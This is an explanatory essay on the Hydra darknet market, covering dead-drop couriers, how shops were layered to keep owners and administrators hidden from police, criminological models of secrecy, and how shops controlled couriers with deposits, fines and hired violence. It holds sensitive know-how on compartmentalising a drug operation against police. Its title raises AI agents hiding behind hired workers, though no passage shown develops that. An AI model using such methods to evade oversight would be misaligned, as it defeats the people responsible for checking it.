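# Hydra's dead-drop couriers, and whether AI agents could hide behind hired workers in the same way

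## What was Hydra, and what did its couriers do?

Hydra was a Russian-language online market, mainly for illegal drugs, that ran from 2015 until German police seized its servers in April 2022. By then it was the largest market of its kind in the world. Thousands of independent sellers rented space on it. They paid couriers to hide small packages of drugs around a city, a delivery method that sellers in the West rarely used. A buyer paid online, received a location and a photograph, and went to find the package. The courier never met the buyer or the seller.

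### How a darknet market works

Hydra was a darknet market, a trading site that people reach through anonymising software and where independent sellers offer mostly illegal goods for cryptocurrency. The software is usually Tor, a free program that hides a user's network address and opens sites that ordinary search engines do not list. Turovsky (2016), in *The encrypted Underground*, traces the technology to a US Navy laboratory in the mid-1990s. Tor also hides the location of the site itself, which, as Ducklin explains in *Serious Security*, makes such sites hard for police to find and take down.

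Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send to each other without a bank. Almost all trade on Hydra took place in Bitcoin, the best-known kind, according to The Block's *Exploring Hydra, the post-Soviet black market* (2021), whose reporter toured the site. The U.S. Department of the Treasury noted in *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market* that criminals who use Bitcoin often wrongly believe that nobody can trace it.

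Anonymity also makes it hard to trust anyone. A buyer who pays for drugs and gets nothing cannot go to the police and does not know who cheated them. Silk Road, which opened in 2011 and was the first modern darknet market, had to solve this problem before it could grow. It did so with a central administration that set and enforced rules, escrow, and public reviews, according to *A Narcotics Everything Store*, a Vital City article by the criminologist Alex Knorre, who co-wrote a 2023 study of Hydra. In escrow, the market holds the buyer's payment and releases it to the seller only once the buyer is satisfied with the goods. Reviews give anonymous sellers a reputation to protect. On Hydra, buyers rated sellers out of five stars and the site displayed the ratings prominently, according to *U.S. and German law enforcement investigation leads to shutdown* (2022), in which the IRS, the US tax agency,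 announced the seizure.

### Why Russian sellers did not use the post

Silk Road's sellers sent their drugs by mail, and Western darknet markets have largely kept to that method. One person with a supply of drugs can serve a whole country from a single address, so Western sellers can work alone or in small teams, according to *Breaking Klad* (Daly and Shortis, 2024), a study of the Russian trade. But the buyer has to give an address, and the parcel travels through a postal system that the state can inspect. Pamela Clegg, who headed investigations at the cryptocurrency-tracing firm CipherTrace, told The Block that the post was "obviously a weak link".

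Russian sellers used dead drops instead. A dead drop is a hiding place where one person leaves a package for another to collect, so that they never meet. This removes the need for names and home addresses, but a shop must have a worker in each city it serves to hide the packages, and it must keep that worker supplied. This worker is the courier (in Russian, *kladman*, roughly "stash man"). A seller can fill postal orders without employees, but can hardly avoid hiring couriers to serve more than one city by dead drop.

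The people whom Daly and Shortis interviewed mostly gave practical reasons why this happened in Russia in particular. The Russian post was slow, unreliable and heavily monitored, whereas a dead drop could get drugs to a customer the same day. Buying on the street carried a high risk of arrest or robbery. Alexei Lakhov, of the Eurasian Harm Reduction Association, recalled that customers might wait hours for a dealer at a spot the police knew, hoping that nobody would rob them. Interviewees also said that Russia had good digital services and that its police could not keep up with online crime.

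These are explanations after the fact, and Daly and Shortis write that they cannot be sure why the system took hold where it did. The practice is older than the markets. Russian court documents from 2010 show retail dealers already using dead drops, before Silk Road opened. The markets later organised the practice on a national scale.

Lakhov spoke of an "illusion" of safety, and he seems to have been right about buyers. Meylakhs and Saidashev, who observed Hydra from 2019 to 2021 for *A qualitative analysis of the Russian cryptomarket Hydra* (2021), concluded that dead drops put buyers at higher risk of arrest than posted parcels, because buyers had to go out and search the streets. Sellers gained more from dead drops, because the owner of a dead-drop shop can leave all the outdoor work to someone else, while a postal seller who works alone has to take parcels to the post in person.

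### RAMP and the sale of locations

The Russian Anonymous Marketplace, or RAMP, was the leading Russian darknet market before Hydra. It opened in 2012, and an administrator who called himself Darkside ran it. RAMP was more like a noticeboard than a web shop. The Moscow Times' *Russia Takes Down Dark Web Drug Market* (2017) put its membership at about 14,000 and described a forum where buyers found dealers and then did their business elsewhere. In 2016 Turovsky found more than a hundred shops on it. Each paid a monthly fee, from $300 into the thousands, and RAMP took no commission. Its income was about $250,000 a year, a tiny amount compared with Hydra's later income. Buyer and seller had to agree on every purchase in a private encrypted chat.

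Couriers used to hide a package after a customer had paid for it. RAMP's lasting contribution was to reverse this order. By 2015, according to Daly and Shortis, RAMP had shops hide packages in bulk and then sell the locations.

Because the package is hidden before it is sold, the buyer no longer waits for a courier to make a trip. The courier no longer works to a particular customer's order, and can hide a batch that strangers buy over the following week. The buyer is paying for the package's location, which a website can send automatically. RAMP, with its private chats, made little use of this automation, but Hydra used it heavily. Meylakhs and Saidashev list instant purchases among the services that Hydra automated. Jones, in *'Treasure hunter' dark web marketplace Hydra seized and shuttered*, says that buyers received coordinates as soon as they paid, or could pre-order instead.

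Hydra began in 2015 as a merger of two smaller markets, WayAway and LegalRC, which had specialised in synthetic drugs. For two years, Hydra and RAMP launched cyber-attacks on each other, poached each other's staff and published the identities of each other's workers. Hydra had better connections to chemists and to Chinese makers of the ingredients, so its shops could offer cheap synthetic stimulants in places that imported drugs seldom reached.

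RAMP closed in 2017, and accounts differ on who deserves the credit. A deputy interior minister told a member of parliament that his ministry had taken the site down that July. Daly and Shortis write that Russian authorities have never completely shut down a Russian-speaking darknet market of any note, and they describe a RAMP that arrests of senior traffickers had weakened and that was already losing to Hydra. The two versions can be partly reconciled if the police finished off a market that was failing anyway. (A forum for ransomware criminals took over the name in 2021, as CloudSEK's *The Rise and Fall of RAMP* recounts. It was a different business.)

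### The platform and the shops

The couriers worked for the shops on Hydra rather than for Hydra itself. A shop was an independent seller that rented space on the platform and employed its own staff. The market administrators owned and ran the platform, and their relationship to the shops was roughly that of a shopping centre's owner to its tenants. Russian platforms of this type charge a licence fee to start selling, a monthly rent, a commission on every sale and an extra fee for a prominent position on the site, according to Daly and Shortis. Vlad Cuiujuclu, an investigator at the security firm Flashpoint, told The Block that the percentage Hydra took depended on a shop's revenue.

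Each shop handled everything involving its drugs, including buying or making them, setting prices, and hiring and paying the people who moved them. Opening a shop did not take much money. One owner said that she had started on Hydra with 100,000 rubles (about $1,000), which covered the first rent and her other initial costs. She employed six couriers, a chemist, a warehouse keeper and a shop operator, who worked online, passing instructions to couriers and dealing with buyers. Another owner, who began on Hydra and had moved to a successor market by 2024, told Daly and Shortis that he had 40 couriers in two cities, three warehouses, three shop operators and a trainer for new couriers. He put his turnover at 80 to 90 million rubles a year, or somewhat under a million dollars.

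The administrators nonetheless governed this trade closely. The Block reported that shops had to keep more than 90 percent of their reviews positive, submit their drugs for laboratory tests, and complete 50 sales before withdrawing their Bitcoin. The last rule made quick frauds unprofitable and hindered police officers posing as sellers. Meylakhs and Saidashev found formal rules, enforced by fines, for every aspect of using the market. Hydra's staff ruled on disputes between buyers and shops. The site had a job board where shops looked for workers. It also sold online classes that taught couriers how to reduce their risks, according to Vital City.

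So the administrators earned a share of every package that a courier hid and a customer bought. They also helped train couriers, but did not themselves have to hire, pay or supply them.

### The path of one package

Hydra's shops advertised mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant that is cheap to make, more than any other drug. The following outline of how a gram of it might reach a customer comes mainly from Daly and Shortis, whose interviewees had worked at most of the stages.

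A chemist makes the drug, either as the shop's employee or as an outside supplier. A carrier brings it in bulk to the city where the shop will sell it. There the warehouse keeper takes charge of the stock and divides it into master stashes, which are bulk packages for couriers that might weigh 100 to 200 grams. The warehouse keeper leaves a master stash at a dead drop, and the shop operator sends the location to a courier, who collects it.

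The courier divides the master stash into retail packages, typically of half a gram to three grams, unless the warehouse keeper has already done so. The courier then hides each package separately in a park, a street, the yard of an apartment block or another place open to the public. For each package, the courier uploads a location, photographs and written directions to the shop, together known in the trade as "the quest". The shop can then list the package for sale.

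A customer chooses a drug and an amount from the shop's listings for a convenient part of town and pays in Bitcoin. Hydra holds the money and shows the customer directions to the package. Once the customer has found it and left a review, Hydra passes the payment to the shop, minus a commission. The courier receives a fee for each package. If the customer finds nothing, the shop operator handles the complaint and may ask the courier to help. Such complaints are routine because directions can be poor and thieves make a living by searching likely spots.

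The drugs change hands by dead drop twice, first from warehouse keeper to courier and then from courier to customer. Couriers spend most of their working time on the steps between the two. A former courier reported making 10 to 15 drops a day. At that rate, a master stash of 100 one-gram packages would last between a week and ten days.

### How large Hydra grew

When the German police closed Hydra in April 2022, they counted 17 million customer accounts and 19,000 seller accounts (The Moscow Times, 2022). Ducklin points out that one buyer may have held several accounts, and some users opened sham shops purely to launder money through Hydra, according to the IRS announcement. The number of real shops was much lower than the number of seller accounts. Soshnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Association of Drugs for Sale on the Internet and Official Health Indicators*, copied Hydra's listings repeatedly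 during 2019 and found 3,045 sellers offering drugs in amounts of five grams or less. Daly and Shortis report at least 4,500 active shops at the time of the closure.

Hydra's revenue grew from under $10 million in 2016 to over $1.3 billion in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. By the IRS figures, the market received about $5.2 billion in cryptocurrency from 2015 onwards and accounted for an estimated 80 percent of all cryptocurrency transactions involving darknet markets in 2021. Knorre's essay puts its annual revenue at about $1.7 billion, nearly ten times that of the next largest market, Dream Market. These sums cover all the money that passed through the site. Most of it belonged to the shops, and the administrators kept their fees and commission. Some of it came from forged documents, stolen data and money laundering rather than drugs.

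Knorre and his co-authors estimated that 69 percent of Russia's population, about 100 million people, lived in places where Hydra's shops operated. Daly and Shortis, drawing on the same research, report that the shops operated in more than 1,100 cities, towns and villages.

They also take from it the most quoted figure about the couriers' work: in April 2020, shops advertised more than 417,000 hidden packages across Russia, over 78,000 of them in greater Moscow. Mephedrone made up 31 percent and cannabis 18 percent. The figure counts listed packages, which might lie unsold for weeks or be found by a thief or a police officer before any customer reached them. *Breaking Klad* later gives the number as a monthly rate of more than 400,000 drops, but a count of advertisements cannot establish a rate. The true rate could have been higher if packages sold quickly and couriers replaced them, and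 would have been lower if they sold slowly. April 2020 was also an odd month to choose because Russia was under lockdown, and Soshnikov and colleagues note that the restrictions on leaving home cut the supply of drugs.

The size of the workforce is even less certain. Daly and Shortis say that Hydra's shops employed tens of thousands of couriers and online staff. A total of 20,000 would average between four and five workers for each of the 4,500 shops, fewer than at the two shops described above. The listings suggest a smaller workforce, though still well over a thousand people hiding drugs for employers they had never met. If couriers hid all 417,000 packages within the month, each working five days a week and making 10 to 15 drops a day, the work would have taken between 1,300 and 1,900 of them. The two estimates would be closer if many couriers worked only occasionally or soon quit, or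 if the listings missed packages that sold quickly.

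## Who knew whom between the courier and the market's administrators?

In a well-staffed shop, a courier got drugs from the warehouse keeper, instructions from the shop operator, and pay from a third person, the shop owner, who controlled the Bitcoin. Vorobyov writes in *Dopeworld’s deep dive into Hydra and one of its Russian cyber queen-pins* that "no-one in the operation needs to know each other." The piece draws on his interview with a former Hydra courier he calls Galina.

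That is roughly right about names and faces. But people who work together have to know something about each other, even if only an account name and a package's location, and police can use that too.

### Six roles and their contacts

The tasks and contacts in the table come from Daly and Shortis, and the last column follows from the contacts. Several of their interviewees worked on the markets that replaced Hydra in 2022 and used a similar model, so some details may differ from how Hydra worked.

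| Role | Task | Dealt with | What an arrest could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Collected master stashes and hid retail packages | The shop operator, by chat | Packages that buyers had not yet collected, the operator's account name, records of pay |
| Warehouse keeper | Stored a shop's stock in one area and left master stashes | Operators, managers and carriers | The stock, the places where master stashes lay, the accounts of operators and carriers |
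| Carrier | Moved drugs in bulk between regions | Producers and warehouse keepers | A delivery in progress, and so whoever came to collect it |
| Shop operator | Sent locations to couriers, helped buyers, handled disputes | Couriers, warehouse keepers, buyers and the owner, all online | Chats with much of the staff, any identity documents the operator could open, the owner's account name |
| Shop owner | Controlled strategy, supply, pay and the shop's Bitcoin | Operators or managers, suppliers, market staff, sometimes other shops | The shop's money, suppliers and staff, but perhaps only account names on the market's side |
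| Market administrator | Ran the platform, charged the shops and enforced the rules | Platform staff and the shops' accounts | Servers, money held in escrow, the records of every shop |

Messages and drugs took different routes through a shop. Daly and Shortis print a diagram of one shop, based on information from the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, that uses one kind of line to show who talks to whom and another to show who leaves goods for whom. The operator who messaged a courier, often from home, didn't need to touch the drugs, and the warehouse keeper who supplied them didn't need to talk to the courier. An arrested courier could therefore give police the account name of an operator who held no drugs and the location of an empty hiding place where the warehouse keeper had once left some.

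The shop in the diagram also has a separate operator and warehouse keeper for each of its two cities, St Petersburg and Rostov-on-Don. If police had arrested everyone they could trace in Rostov, the St Petersburg staff might have kept working.

In general, people who knew more spent less time outdoors with drugs. Couriers knew the least and spent the most time outside. Warehouse keepers, often trusted couriers whom shops had promoted, made far fewer drops but faced long sentences if police caught them with many kilos. Operators and owners did not have to go out. Carriers were the exception, because they travelled long distances with large amounts and also knew people well above the couriers.

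### Two breaks in the chain

The first gap in who knew whom was between the courier and the shop owner. The owner with 40 couriers in two cities told Daly and Shortis that he had little idea who they were. He had gathered from colleagues who worked more closely with them that most were men in their twenties. When one stopped answering, he could not tell whether the courier had overdosed, stolen the drugs or been caught by the police.

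The owner of a much larger shop, on a market that succeeded Hydra, said that he lived in Geneva and had 300 employees under a management team of 15. Three of his couriers and one of his chemists were under arrest at the time. He evidently knew about the arrests, and they had not led police to him. This is limited evidence, though, because an owner whose couriers had led police to him would not have been giving interviews.

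Small shops had fewer people between the owner and the couriers. In a shop with six couriers and one operator, a hands-on owner might answer the couriers' messages personally. The couriers would then talk to the owner every day without knowing it, and police who arrested one would immediately have the owner's account name. Some couriers also knew the shop's staff before they worked there. Galina got her job at a shop where she had long been a customer and where, she said, the staff knew her well.

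The second break was between the shop and the platform. The administrators could collect their fees and fines through a shop's account, so they did not need its owner's legal name, and the owner did not need theirs. An arrested owner could show police the account names of Hydra's staff and the site's address, which every customer already had. A Russian journalist told Daly and Shortis that the markets had obviously moved their web infrastructure out of Russia, and that their key employees probably lived abroad too. If so, Russian police might have been unable to arrest an administrator even if they had learned the person's name.

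This second break was probably weaker for the biggest shops. Hydra had close ties to large shops that made their own mephedrone. Daly and Shortis found that the later markets also had close relationships with their most favoured shops, but could not tell whether the markets had secretly invested in some of them. The owner of a favoured shop may have known much more about the administrators than the owner of an ordinary shop did.

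People also moved between the ranks, so the ranks were less separate over ten years than on any given day. Galina, who later opened her own shop, said that former employees of other shops had started the vast majority of new ones. One of the owners in *Breaking Klad* had been a courier, an operator and a warehouse keeper before he became an owner. Someone with that career knows how several jobs work, may still know people in them, and has left traces with a former employer from when he was easiest to catch.

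### Who could find whom

Shops usually took a deposit from new couriers as security against theft, but couriers who could not afford one could send photographs of their identity documents instead. Poorer couriers therefore revealed more about themselves. Couriers knew the shop only through a chat account, which the shop could abandon at any time.

A former operator from Moscow said he used passport details and "certain services" to help track down couriers who repeatedly cheated his shop. A courier whom the shop had cheated had no such way of finding the operator. Police who seized an operator's files might find the names of couriers who had sent in documents, but if they seized a courier's phone, they would find the operator's account name and still have to work out whose it was.

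Dead drops were similarly lopsided, because the person who left a package knew where the collector would soon come, and the collector arrived after that person had gone. Some shops used this to punish couriers they suspected of theft, by sending them to a drop where hired enforcers were waiting. Police who had caught a courier were well placed to catch the buyers who came for the courier's packages, but not the warehouse keeper who had left the master stash.

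Drugs moved down the chain from producer to buyer, so an arrest mostly endangered people below the person arrested. This is a problem for police who start by arresting couriers, because couriers have hardly anyone below them except customers.

### What still leaked upward

It also explains why carriers were a weak point. Daly and Shortis note that when police arrest a carrier, they can take control of the carrier's drops and arrest other staff. A carrier is above the warehouse keeper in the supply chain, so the person caught collecting a drop may be the one who holds the shop's stock and talks to its managers. One such arrest could help an investigation more than dozens of courier arrests. Shops that made drugs near their customers needed fewer long journeys, which gave police fewer of these opportunities, but shops that sold cocaine or served distant cities could not do without carriers.

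Information leaked most often through the courier's phone. A criminologist told Daly and Shortis that couriers were exposed because they spent so long outside with something risky, which gave police the chance to stop them, look into their phones and then search them. The phone might hold photographs of packages and conversations with the operator, so police who got into it could learn a great deal even if the courier refused to talk. If they moved quickly, they could also have replied to the operator in the courier's place. The owner who could not tell whether a courier had been arrested or had overdosed would have had trouble noticing.

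Payments left a more durable trace than chat accounts, which a shop could close after an arrest. Vorobyov writes that couriers received Bitcoin, and Bitcoin transactions stay on a public ledger, where a shop could not delete them. If two arrested couriers had received wages from the same wallet, police could have connected them even if neither had heard of the other. The ledger lists addresses rather than people, so police would still have needed another record, such as an exchange's customer files, to identify the wallet's owner.

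Couriers kept running out of drugs, so the shop also had to tell them where to find the next master stash. Galina's master stashes held between 20 and 500 grams and lay deep in the forest, far from Moscow. An officer reading a courier's messages could wait for the next location and seize the drugs there. The shop would lose some stock, but the seizure alone would not catch the warehouse keeper, who would already have left.

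Each of these leaks leads first to an account, a wallet or a place. Police then have to identify the person connected to it, and they have to do this again at every level.

### Secrecy against efficiency

The shops were trying to solve a problem that criminologists call the efficiency/security trade-off, which Morselli, Giguère and Petit set out in 2007. Members of a criminal group work better when they share information and deal with each other freely, but each contact gives police another way to get from one member to the next. Cutting contacts makes the group safer, but also slower, smaller and harder to run.

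Researchers have often explained how secretive a group is by its "time-to-task", meaning how long it can wait before it has to act. Terrorists preparing a single attack can be slow and secretive, while drug dealers have to keep selling. Manzi and Calderoni, who studied how drug organisations survive arrests, report in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* that the evidence for a sharp divide between the two is mixed. Hydra's shops fit the divide badly, because they sold every day but kept their workers about as ignorant of each other as any terrorist cell does.

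The economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac modelled the trade-off mathematically in *How to Organize Crime*, a 2006 working paper whose final version came out in 2008. In their model, a group has N members, each of whom can contribute to its work at a personal cost c. Every contribution is worth λ to each member. A member who thinks only about today contributes nothing, because c is larger than λ. But Nλ is larger than c, so all of them would be better off if everyone contributed. The members cannot sign a contract, so they need another way to hold each other to the work.

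In the model they do this by giving up secrets. If Ann tells Bob something incriminating about herself, such as who she is and where she lives, Bob gains the power to punish her if she shirks. But if police catch Bob, they catch Ann as well. Suppose that police catch any given member directly with probability α, and that an arrest costs the member b. Ann's confession then adds an expected cost of bα(1 − α), since it harms her only when police catch Bob and would not have caught her anyway. The confession is worthwhile for the group if it makes Ann contribute and if her contribution, Nλ − c, is worth more than that cost. (It has no use among very patient members, who cooperate without it, or among very impatient ones, whom even the threat of punishment does not move.)

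The best structure for a criminal group depends on how police find its members. If every member runs the same risk regardless of what they do, the group does best either by splitting into pairs who hold each other's secrets and nobody else's, or by exchanging no secrets at all. If police find people by watching for the crime itself, it can be better for one member to collect everyone's secrets and take no part in the crime.

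Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate this with four members. Each one who works adds 1 to the group's takings and runs a one-in-four risk of direct arrest, and an arrest costs 2. In the centralised version, three members work and the fourth only holds their secrets. The takings are 3, the expected cost of arrests is 3 × 2 × ¼ = 1.5, and the group comes out 1.5 ahead. If all four work in pairs, the takings rise to 4. But each member now goes down if police catch either half of the pair, which has a probability of 7/16, so the arrests cost 4 × 2 × 7/16 = 3.5 and the group is only 0.5 ahead. (Baccara and Bar-Isaac credit the centralised group with 3, because they leave out the cost of the workers' own arrests. It wins either way.)

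A Hydra shop looked a lot like the centralised group. Police caught people who were outside with drugs, while the operator who could look up the couriers' passports was inside with a computer. The match is imperfect because operators did criminal work all day, and were safe mainly because Russian police were bad at finding people online. A deposit also gave a shop some hold over a courier without the courier having to reveal a secret, a possibility that Baccara and Bar-Isaac leave out. Couriers were better off leaving a deposit than a passport, because police who seized the shop's files would not find a passport in them.

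The centralised group's weakness is that police who catch the member in the middle catch everyone. Baccara and Bar-Isaac point out that once such a group has formed, police do best to move all their resources to that member. To do this on Hydra, police would have had to know who the operator was, and the shops had organised themselves so that the people police usually arrested could not identify the operator.

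The model covers little of what happens to a group after the arrests. Manzi and Calderoni simulated this with a computer model of a drug organisation, based on the court records of Operation Beluga, a police investigation of a Camorra clan in Naples. They ran it for five simulated years. The organisation begins with 44 members, of whom five buy drugs, five package them and 34 sell them. In its secure version, it recruits people it trusts and keeps less stock. In its efficient version, it recruits for skill, trades in larger amounts and accepts more risk. The efficient version did better when there were few arrests, and the secure version was more likely to survive when there were many.

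Russian police arrested couriers in large numbers, so on this evidence a shop had good reason to choose security. But Hydra's shops hired strangers through online advertisements, which is closer to how the efficient organisation recruits than the secure one. They could do this because they did not have to trust a courier with much. A bad hire might run off with a master stash, but could not tell police who owned the shop. Compartmentalization thus gave the shops some of the efficiency that it is supposed to take away.

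The former operator from Moscow admitted that he had secretly skimmed his own commission from the shop's Bitcoin transactions. The shop accused him of scamming, but he left unharmed. An owner who knows the staff only by their accounts will find it hard to monitor them and has to tolerate some theft.

### How far a thousand arrests could reach

Baccara and Bar-Isaac mention a variant of their model in which catching one member leads police to the next only some of the time, so members further from the one caught are safer. We can think about arrests on Hydra in roughly the same way. The numbers that follow are invented.

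Suppose that police who arrest a courier must trace three links to reach an administrator: courier to operator, operator to owner, and owner to administrator. Suppose also that they succeed at each link one time in ten. A single arrest then leads to an administrator with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If police make 1,000 arrests and each is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. On these assumptions, administrators should worry, because police who keep arresting couriers will probably reach one of them eventually.

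The assumption that each courier offered an independent route to the administrators is doubtful, because the couriers' shops all rented from the same few administrators. If those administrators never let any shop learn who they were, the chance of reaching them through a courier would be zero, however many couriers were arrested.

Police would not know in advance whether the last link was closed. Suppose it has a nine-in-ten chance of being closed to everyone and a one-in-ten chance of being open to everyone, while the two lower links work as before. A single arrest still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the top, and the odds differ from the earlier case only over many arrests.

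| Couriers arrested | Chance of reaching an administrator if every link is independent | Chance if the last link is open to all or closed to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the chance never rises above 10 percent, however many couriers police arrest. Police would also take a long time to notice this limit, because the two columns are still close after 100 arrests. A force that had made no progress by then could reasonably blame bad luck and keep arresting couriers.

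Shop owners had some of the same protection, but less of it. Suppose police arrest all 40 couriers of a shop with one operator and one owner, and have a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of the two links, from courier to operator and from operator to owner. If the 40 arrests were independent attempts, police would find the owner about 33 percent of the time. But the couriers share an operator, so if police can't get from the operator to the owner after one arrest, they can't after any of the others, and the chance falls to just under 10 percent. If police did the same to 100 such shops, they should expect to find about ten owners, because each owner arranged his or her own concealment and some will have done it badly. The platform's administrators had to get theirs right only once, because the same barrier separated them from every shop on Hydra.

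So when police repeatedly arrest couriers, one reliable barrier that everyone shares protects the administrators better than many unreliable ones. The calculation underestimates the police in one respect, because it treats each arrest as a complete success or a complete failure, whereas clues can add up. A wallet address that is no help in one case may identify someone when it turns up in five. Clues from many couriers would have helped most against the shops, whose wallets paid those couriers, and least against the administrators, who did not pay them.

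A shared barrier also has a drawback for the people behind it. If it turns out to be open, it is open to everyone, and the 1,000 arrests in the example would almost certainly lead police to the administrators. The barrier also blocks only investigators who work their way up through the shops. Police can sometimes find a market's servers directly, without a courier's information. German police found Hydra's 55 servers through a technical investigation that they called extremely complex.

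## How did shops control and replace workers they never met?

A courier who collected a master stash could keep the drugs and stop answering messages. The shop could not sue or call the police, and because its staff never met its couriers, it might not know whom to look for.

The temptation to steal depended on what a courier could do with the drugs. A shop owner told Daly and Shortis that shops paid about 700,000 rubles for a kilo of mephedrone in 2024. At that price, a 100-gram master stash cost a shop about 70,000 rubles. A courier who hid it as 100 packages, at 800 rubles each, earned 80,000. A courier who stole it and could resell it only at the wholesale price would have made slightly less, but avoided a week or more of dangerous work. One with customers could have sold it by the gram for 230,000 rubles in a big city and up to 600,000 in parts of Siberia. Many couriers also used drugs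 themselves, which gave them another reason to steal.

Small thefts were harder to spot. A courier could report a package that did not exist, or dilute the stock and keep the difference. Sergei, a dealer whom The Moscow Times (2017) interviewed, found that one of his couriers was cutting amphetamine with aspirin. Customers had complained, and the photographs they sent did not match his own pictures of the stash. Sergei let the courier go. "He didn't mind," he said, which suggests that dismissal did little harm to a courier who could answer another advertisement the same day.

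### Who took the work

Shops found applicants easily by advertising on Hydra's job board, on the messaging app Telegram and in graffiti. Some paid their operators a bonus for each courier they recruited, and the largest had managers whose only job was hiring. An advertisement for Hydra's "School of Kladmen", which The Block saw in 2021, listed computer skills, "cool-headedness and orderliness" and an "absence of unhealthy habits" as requirements. Applicants also had to write clearly, since buyers had to find packages from the courier's directions.

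Shops could not insist on all this. A Russian lawyer told Daly and Shortis that most of the couriers he met were 18 to 25 years old and wanted money for drugs, debts, a phone or a place of their own. Many had first been customers. Police in the Rostov region say the typical courier there is a young man with no criminal past, according to 161.ru's *«Просто бизнес»* (2026). Others are older. Newslab.ru's *В Красноярске администратора магазина будут судить за подработку наркокурьером* (2026) reports that a 35-year-old store administrator and mother of two took courier work to pay off her loans. Police seized more than half a kilo of drugs from her.

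These recent cases come from the markets that replaced Hydra, but the advertisements have changed little and still promise good money for simple work. Касаткин (2026), in *«Легкие» ₽30 тыс. в неделю и уголовная статья*, describes recruiters near Moscow who offer schoolchildren 30,000 rubles a week.

### Deposits and documents

Shops took a cash deposit from most new couriers. The amount varied with the city and the type of drug, which makes sense because a gram of cocaine sold for more than five times as much as a gram of mephedrone.

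Shops took only small deposits from couriers, so a courier who stole a full master stash could forfeit the deposit and still come out ahead. A deposit worth as much as the stash would have removed most of the reason to steal it, but that meant 70,000 rubles, about three weeks' average pay, and few people with that much to spare wanted to work as couriers. Shops demanded large deposits only from warehouse keepers and carriers, who handled kilos and earned enough to pay.

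Some couriers sent photographs of their identity documents instead of paying at the start, which let shops hire people with no savings. But a shop could not be sure that a passport was real, because sellers on Hydra also offered forged documents. Even a real passport did not recover stolen drugs, and it was useful only if the shop was prepared to expose the courier or send someone to the address.

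Shops could also limit what a new courier could steal by entrusting them with little at first. "The longer you work the more you're entrusted with," said a courier in Kyrgyzstan, where shops had copied the Russian system. Galina, the former Hydra courier whom Vorobyov interviewed, began with hashish, ecstasy and amphetamine, moved on to mephedrone and was given cocaine only towards the end. Small stashes meant more trips for the warehouse keeper, and a patient thief could still work honestly until the shop handed over something worth taking.

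### Training, reviews and fines

Many losses came from honest mistakes. If a courier chose a bad spot or wrote confusing directions, the buyer got nothing and the shop had to settle a complaint. Hydra updated RAMP's manual for couriers, known as the Kladman's Bible, which runs to 26 pages. Some shops also sent out their own teaching materials or employed a trainer.

An employer who expects to lose a worker within months has little reason to spend much on training. A manual avoids this problem because it costs no more to give to a thousand couriers than to ten. Hydra could also afford to prepare courses that no single shop would have paid for, because it earned commission from every shop and so still benefited when a trained courier moved to another one.

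Once a courier was working, the buyers did most of the supervising. They went to each hiding place, which no manager could do safely, and reported whether the package was there. Shops paid almost nothing for these reports and took them seriously because bad reviews reduced sales.

A shop cannot tell from a complaint who is at fault. The courier may have stolen the package, a passing thief or a police officer may have found it, or the directions may have been poor. The buyer may also be lying. A former shop operator in Moscow said customers often tried to cheat his shop by claiming they had received the wrong drug.

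A shop could look for couriers with unusually many complaints, but this is slow and error-prone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of an honest courier's packages go missing, and that a dishonest courier steals another 5 percent. After 20 drops, the shop expects one complaint about the honest courier and two about the thief, which is too small a difference to reliably tell them apart. After 100 drops, it expects five and ten. If it then acts against everyone with at least ten complaints, it catches slightly more than half of such thieves, but it also accuses about 3 percent of the honest couriers, or roughly one person in a shop with 40 of them. Raising the threshold would accuse fewer honest couriers but miss more thieves.

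Shops dealt with part of this uncertainty by making couriers pay for missing packages, whatever the cause. The courier in Kyrgyzstan said the worst thing was a buyer who could not find the drugs, because "they'll take it from your salary". At 2024 prices, deducting the retail value of one gram of mephedrone would have cancelled a courier's pay for three to eight drops. Fines gave couriers a reason to hide packages well and write clear directions. But couriers also paid for thefts by strangers, and fines had no effect on anyone who had already left with more than the shop owed them.

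### Promotion

Jobs above courier paid much more. A Russian journalist told Daly and Shortis that a warehouse keeper could earn up to 2 million rubles a month, about nine times what a busy courier made. A courier who hoped for that job had a reason not to steal a 100-gram stash. Promoting couriers also helped shops choose reliable workers, because a record of completed drops was better evidence than a stranger's application.

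But there were few such jobs. Even the owner with 40 couriers needed only a handful of warehouse keepers and operators, and the people already in those jobs had good reason to stay. Couriers who planned to quit once they had paid their debts might not care about promotion. Those who did care learned how a shop worked, and some, like Galina, left to open their own. By 2024 couriers were also moving into making drugs, using instructions and equipment that shops supplied. This kept ambitious workers in the business without making them wait for a warehouse job to open.

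### Hired enforcers

Shops also hired people to hurt couriers. Russians call them "sportsmen", after the boxers and judo fighters who worked for criminal gangs in the late 1980s and the 1990s. TalkingDrugs' *Cyber Narcos* describes how they found customers on the same sites and Telegram channels as the shops. According to Daly and Shortis, the sportsmen's targets included couriers who had stolen drugs, attracted too many complaints or tried to quit, as well as thieves who searched for hidden packages.

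Enforcers beat couriers with fists and metal bars and broke their fingers. In the worst cases they mutilated or sexually assaulted them, and at least one courier died. They often filmed the attack, made the victim apologise on camera and posted the video online. Some Telegram groups held as many as 2,000 of these videos.

Filming an attack could make violence worthwhile even for a shop that had little hope of getting its drugs back, because the video frightened everyone who watched it, including couriers the shop could not have found. Attacks were also cheap. In March 2024 Russia's interior ministry released a video of two young men setting fire to the door of a flat in Cheboksary, allegedly the home of a courier suspected of theft. A shop had allegedly paid them 10,000 rubles, as much as a courier earned for about a dozen drops.

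Recruiters still threaten couriers. *19-летней зеленоградке предложили работать закладчицей, а затем стали угрожать и требовать деньги* (Ишшуев, 2026) reports that a 19-year-old woman near Moscow accepted an offer on a messaging app to work as a dead-drop courier. Her recruiters then threatened her and demanded money, and she was eventually arrested. Police there also described a paid arson attack on the door of a flat over an alleged drug debt.

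Enforcers could hurt only people they could find. A courier who had left a deposit instead of a passport was fairly safe after stealing a stash, because even luring them to a dead drop worked only if they still wanted more drugs to hide. Violence therefore fell most heavily on couriers who had left a passport because they couldn't afford a deposit. Some of them will have been innocent, since a shop that judged couriers by complaints could mistake bad luck for theft.

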